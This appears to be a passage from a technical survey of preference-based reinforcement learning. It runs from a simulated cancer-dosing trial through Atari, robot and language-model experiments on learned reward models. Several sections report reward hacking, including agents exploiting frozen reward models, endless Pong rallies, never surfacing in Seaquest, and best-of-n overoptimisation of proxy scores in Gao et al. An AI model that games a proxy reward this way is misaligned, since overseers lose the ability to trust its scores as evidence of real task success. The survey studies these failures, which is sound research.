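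They did show that, under fairly mild continuity conditions, some random mixture of policies never loses to another policy more than half the time. For A, B and C, this mixture uses A 41 per cent of the time and B and C about 29 per cent each. Its mean return is about 4.1, below A's 5, so even a search that found the ideal solution under comparisons could end with a lower return than was available.

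### The simulated patient

Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, built the disease model that the experiment used. It represents a generic cancer and does not reproduce any particular one. A patient has a tumour size S and a toxicity level X, which measures how badly the treatment has affected general health. Each month for six months, the policy chooses a dose D between 0 and 1, and the state changes as follows:

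Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + 0.1 · max(Xₜ, X₀) − 1.2 · (Dₜ − 0.5), as long as Sₜ > 0

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + 0.15 · max(Sₜ, S₀) + 1.2 · (Dₜ − 0.5)

A high dose shrinks the tumour and raises toxicity. Once the tumour reaches zero, it does not return. The probability of dying in a given month is

1 − exp(−exp(−4 + S + X))

which comes to 13 per cent when S and X are both 1, and 63 per cent when both are 2.

The dose shrinks the tumour by exactly as much as it raises toxicity, and the risk of death depends only on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. A month's dose therefore has no effect on that month's risk unless it removes the tumour completely. The benefit comes later, because a cured patient can stop treatment and let the toxicity fall. For a patient who starts with S and X both at 1, three months at full dose followed by three months without treatment gives a 22 per cent chance of survival under these equations,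 compared with 6 per cent for a half dose every month.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues replaced the large network in APRIL's cancer task with a policy that had two weights, one for tumour size and one for toxicity. A logistic function converted the weighted sum into a dose. Searching over two numbers is a very small problem, so the experiment is mainly informative about the signals and provides little evidence of how either search would scale.

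The numerical reward is −60 in the month a patient dies. In any other month, as Busa-Fekete and colleagues write it, the reward includes 15 points if the tumour is gone. It also includes 5 points for tumour size and 5 for toxicity. Each 5 becomes −5 if that quantity has risen by more than half a unit. Zhao and colleagues set a high penalty for death because overall survival is the main outcome in most late-stage clinical trials, and they meant the 15 points as a fairly large bonus for a cure. They acknowledge it is unclear how changing these numbers would change the best treatment.

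The reward values can produce odd totals, with a patient who dies scoring higher than one who survives. If a patient's tumour disappears in the first month but toxicity rises sharply, the next four months add 25 each, and the total is at least 40 even if the patient dies in the sixth. A patient who survives all six months with stable toxicity, but whose tumour grows by more than half a unit every month, has a total of 0.

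The preference rule, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues took from earlier work on the same problem, needs no such numbers:

- A patient who survives is preferred to one who dies.
- Two patients who both die are incomparable.
- Of two survivors, one is preferred if both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size are lower. If one patient does better on toxicity and the other on tumour size, they are incomparable.

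A program applied this rule to the simulated histories, so no doctor judged anything.

### Results in two settings

Both searches used seven offspring and three parents. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tuned the initial step size and δ by expected return and gave PB-EDPS the same values, which if anything favoured EDPS. After 10,000 training episodes, they tested each learned policy on 300 new virtual patients, and they repeated the whole process 100 times. They also compared constant doses, random doses and two other learning methods. SARSA(λ) learns the value of each dose in each state from the numerical reward. Preference-based policy iteration (PBPI) uses comparisons to learn which dose to prefer in each state.

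In the first setting, with the risk of death given above, more than 80 per cent of patients died under every policy. SARSA(λ) learned fastest and reached about the same cumulative reward as EDPS and PB-EDPS, while PBPI reached a lower one. The two preference methods, PB-EDPS and PBPI, had better survival than the numerical methods up to about 4,000 episodes.

PB-EDPS also ended on the Pareto front for tumour size and toxicity, meaning that no other method did better on both. This is a weak test, since almost any change of dose improves one and worsens the other. Zhao and colleagues had found that their learned treatment did not beat every constant dose on tumour size alone or on toxicity alone, although it beat them all on the sum of the two and on survival.

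High mortality also left the preference methods with little to learn from. If a fraction p of patients die, at least p² of the comparisons involve two deaths, which is 72 per cent of them when p is 0.85. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore created a second setting with a lower risk, changing the formula to

1 − exp(−exp(−8 + 1.5S + 1.5X))

With S and X both at 1, the monthly risk falls from 13 per cent to under 1 per cent. Survival rates now ranged from roughly 15 to 45 per cent. PB-EDPS and PBPI had better survival than all the other methods and improved faster, but their cumulative reward was no better than that of constant or random dosing.

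*Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, a 2013 workshop paper by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, gives exact death rates for an earlier version of the experiment, with six offspring, 5,000 episodes and noisy readings of the patient's state:

| Method | Deaths within 6 months | Deaths within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| PB-EDPS | 20.9% | 71.1% |
| PBPI | 25.9% | 69.5% |
| EDPS | 28.3% | 72.4% |
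| SARSA(λ) | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| Random dose | 35.5% | 78.5% |

PB-EDPS saved about seven more patients in a hundred than EDPS over six months, but only about one more over twelve months. The six-month rates are far below the 80 per cent or more in the first setting of the 2014 paper, which suggests that the risk parameters differed. The finding that PB-EDPS saved more patients is more believable than the size of the difference.

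### Which return is the true one?

Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded from the second setting that the reward signal "cannot truly express the real objective". If so, whether searching on comparisons instead of numbers helped depends on the measure, because it greatly reduced cumulative reward but improved survival.

By the usual definition, the written reward is the true return here because it defines the task that EDPS and SARSA(λ) were solving. But it is also a substitute, since Zhao and colleagues picked its values by hand to represent what doctors and patients want. A policy that maximises it may do badly on the outcome that led them to set the penalty at 60. The conflict probably appeared in the second setting because patients lived longer there. More months of treatment added more monthly points, so a single penalty of 60 counted for less in the total.

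The result is weaker evidence that comparisons are a better kind of signal than numbers, because the two signals differed in content as well as form. The preference rule puts survival first, and PB-EDPS did well on survival. The written reward trades survival against other things, and EDPS did better than PB-EDPS on that trade-off.

A numerical reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying would have ranked most policies much as PB-EDPS did. With survival at 45 per cent or lower, at most about a fifth of comparisons involve two survivors. The rest depend only on who survived, and for these, win rates and survival rates rank policies in the same order. Busa-Fekete and colleagues ran EDPS only on the written reward, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using comparisons from the effect of putting survival first.

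The preference rule does not always put survival first either when it compares policies instead of patients. Suppose one policy saves 50 per cent of patients and another saves 40 per cent, but the second policy's survivors always have lower toxicity and smaller tumours. The first policy wins the 30 per cent of comparisons in which only its patient lives. The second wins the 20 per cent in which only its patient lives and the 20 per cent in which both live. Both patients die in the remaining 30 per cent, which is split equally between the policies. PB-EDPS would therefore prefer the second policy, 55 per cent to 45, although it lets more patients die. Such clear differences between survivors are probably uncommon in this simulator, because a dose that improves one measure worsens the other, but the method does not rule them out.

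PB-EDPS would also be hard to use with a real doctor as the judge, because seven candidates with 100 rollouts each require up to 210,000 comparisons of patient histories across 21 pairs of policies in one generation. Busa-Fekete and colleagues suggest training a model on the judge's earlier answers to make some of the later comparisons, but this would reintroduce a learned substitute and its errors. Xu, Kamra and Liu later used preference-based methods to learn a reward function from treatment goals in simulated cancer and sepsis, without human involvement while the policy was learning.

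## Learned against true rewards in simulated robots and Atari games

Most later work fits a reward model to a limited number of comparisons instead of having a judge compare every candidate. The historical reference point is an experiment by Christiano and colleagues, who trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task and game has a written reward, which the researchers withheld from the policies under test and used to generate synthetic labels, train baselines and score the results.

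In an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, the judge saw pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps. The policy trained for 50 million steps, so the reward model had to score the steps the judge had not seen.

### Three processes at once

Training consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a policy gradient algorithm updates it to earn more of the reward that the model currently predicts.
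2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories. A judge chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. Another program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy is still learning to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these cope fairly well with a changing reward. They used TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) for the robots and A2C (a variant of A3C) for Atari.

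The reward is the average of the normalised outputs of three neural networks, each trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on its own random resample of the comparisons. To choose pairs for the judge to compare, the program draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks' predictions differ most.

Christiano and colleagues changed the loss to allow for careless answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model implies that errors disappear as the difference between two clips grows, but a tired person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The corrected loss therefore assumes a 10 per cent chance that the judge answers at random, which turns the predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Half of the random answers are right, so the judge is wrong on a clear pair only 5 per cent of the time. If the model scores one clip ten points above the other and the judge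 picks the lower-scored one, the plain loss pulls the two scores together with nearly the maximum force possible for one comparison. The pull under the corrected loss is more than a thousand times weaker.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the information that episode endings can give a policy. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. If an untrained reward model happens to give every step a small positive reward, a robot that stays up longer collects more of it, so the policy can learn to balance without any comparisons. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, which the policy had to learn about from comparisons. In Atari, the game still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that the episode had ended. They also blacked out the on-screen score, because a network could have read the reward from it. Fixed-length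 episodes also remove the zero-point problem described earlier for CartPole.

The researchers also favoured the method by dropping the penalty for large torques from the standard robot rewards. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, but could in principle perceive what the remaining reward measured.

### Human labels, synthetic labels and the true reward

On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight cases, and training with 1,400 synthetic labels gave slightly better results than the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. Training on learned rewards produced similar average scores to training on the true reward but was less stable.

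The Atari results varied much more. With synthetic labels, the policies matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but eventually came close. On Breakout and Space Invaders they improved substantially but never caught up. Policies trained on human labels usually did as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. With 5,500 human labels, the policy failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward.

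Each curve for human labels shows a single run. The other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, so the failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro are much less certain than the results with synthetic labels. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was irregular because a contractor did not follow the labelling schedule.

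Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a run needed only 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing $25. They argued that reducing the number of labels further would therefore save little.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes three behaviours for which no reward existed, taught with the researchers as judges. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars. The demonstrations are impressive, but nobody can calculate a performance gap for them without a true return.

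### When a learned reward beats the true one

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reward model could do better than the true reward it imitates because of shaping, which means giving reward for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. In Pong, the true reward is zero except when someone scores. The reward model is trained only on which of two clips was better, and it can fit a preference for the clip with the point by giving some reward to each frame leading up to it. A policy trained on this model receives reward earlier and more often.

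Human judges can add their own reward shaping. A policy that drives at random in Enduro rarely passes a car, so A3C gets almost no true reward to learn from. The synthetic judge has the same problem because few clips differ in score. The contractors, however, tended to prefer clips in which the driver was getting closer to passing another car.

In Enduro, A3C did better with human labels than with the true reward, but a different algorithm might have done as well without the labels. Christiano and colleagues note that their result was similar to that of DQN, which learns the value of each action and does not use a policy gradient. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues later trained DQN on rewards learned from synthetic labels. DQN scored 1,600 on Enduro, where A3C had scored 0 on such rewards, but about 3,000 on BeamRider,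 where A3C had scored about 10,000. The two experiments used slightly different numbers of labels, but differences this large suggest that the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as who does the labelling.

In Ant, the contractors' instructions put standing upright first and used speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. The gain therefore came partly from a rule the researchers had written down, not only from the contractors' own sense of good movement.

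Human shaping can also hurt performance. Ibarz and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels on nine Atari games and found that human labels were better only on BeamRider. They were clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better under the learned reward by missing the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

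In the cases where shaping worked, the behaviour that judges rewarded led to the goal. A driver who keeps approaching the next car will eventually pass it. Shaping didn't work in the other games because the agent could collect the judges' approval indefinitely without getting any further.

### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time, using synthetic labels. In the most informative test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, and policies trained on a reward model that received no new ones performed poorly. In Pong, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

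The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and rarely scores, so the comparisons contain many lost points and few won ones. A model fitted to them learns to penalize misses and little else. An endless rally is therefore close to ideal under the learned reward, although it earns nothing under the true one. If labels arrived throughout training, the judge would soon see a clip in which the agent wins a point and prefer it to another rally.

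The remaining tests gave more mixed results:

- Choosing pairs by disagreement among the three networks made performance worse on some tasks than choosing them at random.
- Single frames in place of clips needed far more comparisons for the same result on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.
- Fitting the model to the true total reward of each clip, in place of comparisons, worked much worse on the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size. On Atari, where the researchers clipped each reward to between −1 and 1, neither kind of label was consistently better.

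Comparisons beat exact totals, which is surprising because the totals contain strictly more information. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to how the reward model is fitted, since a few very large rewards can dominate a regression but have no special influence on comparisons.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues showed that a reward model can be exploited even after the full labelling schedule. Their agent learned from both expert demonstrations and comparisons. It first imitated the expert, then trained on the learned reward with a version of DQN. The full schedule provided 6,800 labels over 50 million steps, usually from a program with access to the game score. The demonstrations helped greatly in games that require exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone produced no progress.

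The same kind of agent had also been trained on the true reward, which gives a direct comparison for nine games:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

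Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward in two games and scored lower in seven, typically reaching between a third and four-fifths of the true-reward score. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is unequal, because the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's steps while the true reward covered all of them.

Seaquest has by far the largest gap. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and the agent never learned to surface. The penalty for ending a game was small, and staying under water gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also didn't show that bringing divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 or 100, and the label is the same either way. The model can learn the size of the difference only if its training data happens to include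 comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

An agent could play well even when the reward model fit the comparisons poorly. In Enduro, the model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, because cars earn points continuously and the synthetic judge preferred clips that were better by a single point. The model missed many of these small differences but penalized crashes, and the agent drove well.

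For the frozen test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though the reward model was now fixed. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted return rose dramatically. In these three games, the new agents overoptimised reward models that had already supported a successful run.

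The labels covered the first agent's behavior, including its mistakes, but the second agent could make different mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues also blame timing. The learned rewards lined up well with the true ones over 1,000 steps in most games, but less well over 25. If a model gives reward slightly before the scoring event, an agent can keep repeating the actions that lead up to the event without ever scoring. Shaping is useful because it also gives early reward, so this property may help one search and mislead another.

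When labelling continued during training, the policy still found exploits, and the true score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose. The judge then saw the exploit in new clips and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models and concluded that online feedback effectively prevented it in Atari. Most of their evidence comes from a judge that had access to the true score and so always recognised exploits. Human judges sometimes reinforced an error instead of correcting it, as in Pong, where they rewarded easy hits throughout training.

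### Fewer labels and less reliable judges

Policy gradient methods discard most of their experience after each update, which makes them slow and leaves more behaviour to label. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced them with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates them all each time the model is retrained. Before any labelling begins, it also trains the policy with a bonus for reaching states far from those already visited, so that the judge's first comparisons are between recognisably different behaviours rather than random movements.

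With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. It also matched SAC on six manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The 2017 method, rebuilt with PPO and given up to 2,100 labels, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward in the same three walking and running tasks. Each method was compared with its own true-reward baseline, so SAC's strength as an algorithm does not alone explain the difference. Christiano and colleagues had nearly matched true-reward training on their own robot tasks, but their method did not do so on these, even with error-free labels.

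PEBBLE also tested reward learning from comparisons made by its own researchers. A simulated two-legged robot called Walker, trained on the benchmark's reward, earned the maximum score by moving on one leg. Another policy, trained with 200 human comparisons, walked on both legs. The human labels were better only by a standard that the benchmark's reward leaves out. The usual performance gap cannot show this improvement because the one-legged policy already has the highest possible true return.

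Most of PEBBLE's results still depended on a perfect judge. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to test what happens with less reliable ones. It uses two locomotion and two manipulation tasks and six simulated teachers:

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the true reward |
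| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same |
| Myopic | Gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

Myopic gives a step ten places before the end of the clip about a third of the weight of the final step. B-Pref scores locomotion policies by the ratio of their true return to that of a policy trained on the true reward, and manipulation policies by their success rate.

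PEBBLE did better than the reimplemented 2017 method in most cases, especially on manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which can prefer the worse clip. On Quadruped, a difficult walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. This may be because Oracle prefers a slightly better clip just as firmly as a much better one, so the model has to fit many differences that hardly matter.

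Ibarz and colleagues had estimated that their human judges were wrong 5 to 10 per cent of the time and found that these errors did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their loss included the allowance for random answers, whereas the B-Pref models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss. This may explain some of the difference, though the tasks and search methods also differed. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a related technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, but it didn't help.

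The benchmark also clarified the effects of query selection. Choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about helped on Quadruped, while choosing pairs that covered a wide range of behaviour did no better than choosing at random. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

### A population of policies to ask better questions

A policy that maximises the current reward model tends to behave much the same way each time, so its clips are hard to tell apart and comparing them adds little information. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) addresses this by training three policies together on one reward model, in order to make the policies themselves more varied. Akrour's earlier method, APRIL, instead relied on careful selection among candidate demonstrations.

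One policy, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The other two maximise

r̂(s, a) + λ · log q(i | s)

where q is the output of a separate network that looks at a state and guesses which of the three policies produced it. If the network has no idea, q is 1/3 and its logarithm is about −1.1. If it is 95 per cent sure of the right policy, the logarithm is about −0.05. A policy therefore earns more by going where the others do not. It gets this bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, which stops it from becoming different merely by being bad.

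After each round of labelling, the program copies the anchor's networks into the other two policies and switches the bonus off for about 5,000 steps, so that all three can adjust to the new reward. The judge then compares clips from across the population. The program trains every policy with gradients rather than selecting among mutated candidates, so despite its name the method is not an evolutionary search in the earlier sense.

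Driss and colleagues simulated a judge who picks between two clips at random if their true returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the larger return. With ε = 0.1, the judge guesses between clips worth 40 and 44 but answers correctly for clips worth 30 and 44. This judge is more demanding than B-Pref's Equal teacher, which reports close pairs as ties, and seems more realistic than its Mistake teacher, which is equally likely to mislabel obvious and close pairs.

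With perfect labels, PB² did about as well on locomotion as QPA, a leading method that takes its comparisons from the current policy's recent behaviour. PB² did better than QPA when close comparisons became unreliable. On Walker, with 100 labels and ε = 0.1, PB² reached an average return of about 750 over ten runs, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

Driss and colleagues also tested much smaller label budgets on two navigation tasks, averaging five runs. Higher scores are better in this selection of their results:

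| Method | Open arena, 4 labels | Open arena, 10 labels | Maze, 8 labels | Maze, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB² | −211 | −127 | 19 | 146 |
| QPA | −406 | −112 | 31 | 111 |
| PEBBLE | −324 | −165 | 33 | 98 |
| RUNE | −360 | −147 | 36 | 90 |
| Ensemble sampling | −321 | −116 | 30 | 107 |

RUNE rewards the policy for visiting states where the reward model is uncertain. Ensemble sampling keeps PB²'s population of policies but replaces the diversity bonus with a separate reward network for each policy. In the arena, PB² was best with 4 labels, but QPA and ensemble sampling did better with 10. In the maze, PB² came last with 8 labels and first with 20. These results varied widely between runs, so the locomotion result is the stronger evidence.

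Ensemble sampling performed much like QPA on the locomotion tasks too. Driss and colleagues conclude that networks trained on the same comparisons are too similar to represent uncertainty about what the judge wants. If so, this would also help explain why choosing questions by the networks' disagreement had uneven results in 2017.

Driss and colleagues compared PB² only with other preference methods, so their results do not show the performance gap between PB² and training on the true reward. They also argue that people would find the more varied clips easier to judge, but they did not test this with people. The result on Walker is still useful because it shows that PB² copes well with one plausible model of human error.

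### The benchmarks in 2026

Much recent work has moved to training on a fixed set of trajectories and comparisons, without further interaction with the environment. This resembles the start-only labelling that failed in Pong, except that the policy also cannot gather new experience. The policy can still learn from a faulty reward, and nobody can add comparisons when it does.

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model for two Walker tasks and found that its predictions bunched in the middle of the range, while the true rewards were widely spread. Policies derived from the learned reward earned substantially less than those derived from the true reward by the same procedure.

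Their own method learns a general description of the environment from unlabelled data, then uses comparisons to find the task within that description and fine-tune the policy, without fitting a separate reward model. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons, it averaged 847 on four Quadruped tasks, against 631 for the best earlier preference method. Cutting the labels to 200 in a related test lowered performance by only about 10 per cent.

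Yang and colleagues also compared their preference method with five others that received true rewards for 10,000 steps. It averaged 826 on Quadruped, while the best of the others reached 619. On Walker it scored 699, while the best of the others scored 720. Only the preference method fine-tuned its networks for each task, so its higher score on Quadruped does not show that comparisons are more informative than true rewards.

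More labels do not reliably solve the problem with fixed data. *PAWS* (2026) reports results for DPPO, an older method that learns policies from preferences, on eight Meta-World tasks with varying goals. Success rates ranged from 1 to 22 per cent with 50 comparisons and from 1 to 32 per cent with 500. The rate rose by more than five percentage points on only one task, and it fell by seven on another.

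Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid human labelling altogether. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge images of a robot arm in Meta-World. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that labels from such models can be inconsistent and differ from what people want. They instead reuse comparisons from related tasks to label behaviour in a new one, and report results at least as good as those of methods trained on human feedback for the new task.

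Tests with human judges remain less common than simulated ones. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels for locomotion and maze tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of test more directly by training the same method on scripted and human labels for seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, though on one of the Walker datasets the score fell from 108 to 91. Two of the Meta-World tasks have identical scores and spreads for scripted labels, which looks like a copying error.

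Three of those seven datasets, including the one with the large fall, come from D4RL, a popular collection of stored robot trajectories. Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL in their main tests because policies trained on fixed data can do well even when the reward labels are wrong, a known problem called survival instinct. Similar scores for human and scripted labels on such data may therefore mean only that the labels hardly mattered.

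## Language models trained against a proxy with a known true score

Language models have no written reward that an experimenter could hide from the learner, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) treated the score of a large reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies while recording the gold score.

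Ibarz and colleagues had already seen Atari scores collapse while the predicted return rose, but only in a few games with one reward model each. Labels from a gold model cost much less than human labels, so Gao and colleagues could repeat the experiment with many proxies and track the true score through its full rise and fall.

### The gold model and its proxies

The experiment copied the setting of InstructGPT, in which a language model follows written instructions of many kinds. It had four stages:

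1. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human demonstrations to get the initial policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters.
2. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons for InstructGPT, scored each answer, and the higher score always won. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 served only for testing.
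3. The researchers fitted proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to the other 90,000 comparisons, or to fewer when they were studying the effect of data.
4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both scores along the way.

The scores are shifted so that the initial policy averages zero, and the gold score is scaled to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. These scores alone do not give the performance gap, because measuring it would require another policy optimised directly on the gold score.

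The paper includes the answers that best-of-n picked for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
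| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

On this prompt, the selected answer was right with ten samples but wrong with thirty. The gold score varies irregularly on a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the average gold score well:

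Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers found the formulas by trying various forms on their data, without deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using samples up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

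Each peak lies where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d\* = α/2β and R(d\*) = α²/4β

A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but this is the position of the peak and not its height. For reinforcement learning,

α − β log d − β = 0, so d\* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d\*) = βd\*

The paper plots the fitted coefficients without printing their values, so the example below uses invented round numbers:

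| | Best-of-n, α = 0.6, β = 0.15 | Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gold score at twice that d | 0 | 0.45 |

With these numbers, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at about 147 samples. It drops to 0.40 at 60,000 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence. PPO has no such limit and can go past its peak simply by training for longer.

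### Proxy size, data and distance

With the policy and the data fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of proxy parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β raises the peak gold score considerably because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the peak from 0.74 to 0.93 and nearly doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

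More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the test loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from chance, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

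Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same proxy than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy because it started from better answers. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

The true score peaked and then fell over a much larger range of KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each PPO step starts from the previous step's policy, and PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence comes from changes in wording that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount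 of optimisation across methods.

The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO needed a larger rise in the proxy score for the same early gain in the gold score, but then reached a higher gold peak. These curves may not hold for other search methods, such as evolution strategies on language models.

A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but it did not improve the gold score at that divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, which had the same effect as ending training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

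The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough value for fresh labels. Suppose researchers refit the proxy at k evenly spaced points, so that each version covers a distance of d/k, and suppose α and β stay the same. Adding up the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to 1.76. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it must fail at some point because the score it predicts grows without limit as k rises. The direction of the predicted effect is consistent with the Atari experiments that used frozen reward models.

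### The gold score is a model's opinion

The main weakness of the design is that the true score comes from a gold model, which is itself a reward model with errors of its own. On the riddle, the gold model gave the wrong answer, the pothole, 0.55 and the right answer, the sponge, 0.48, so the experiment counted the wrong answer as better.

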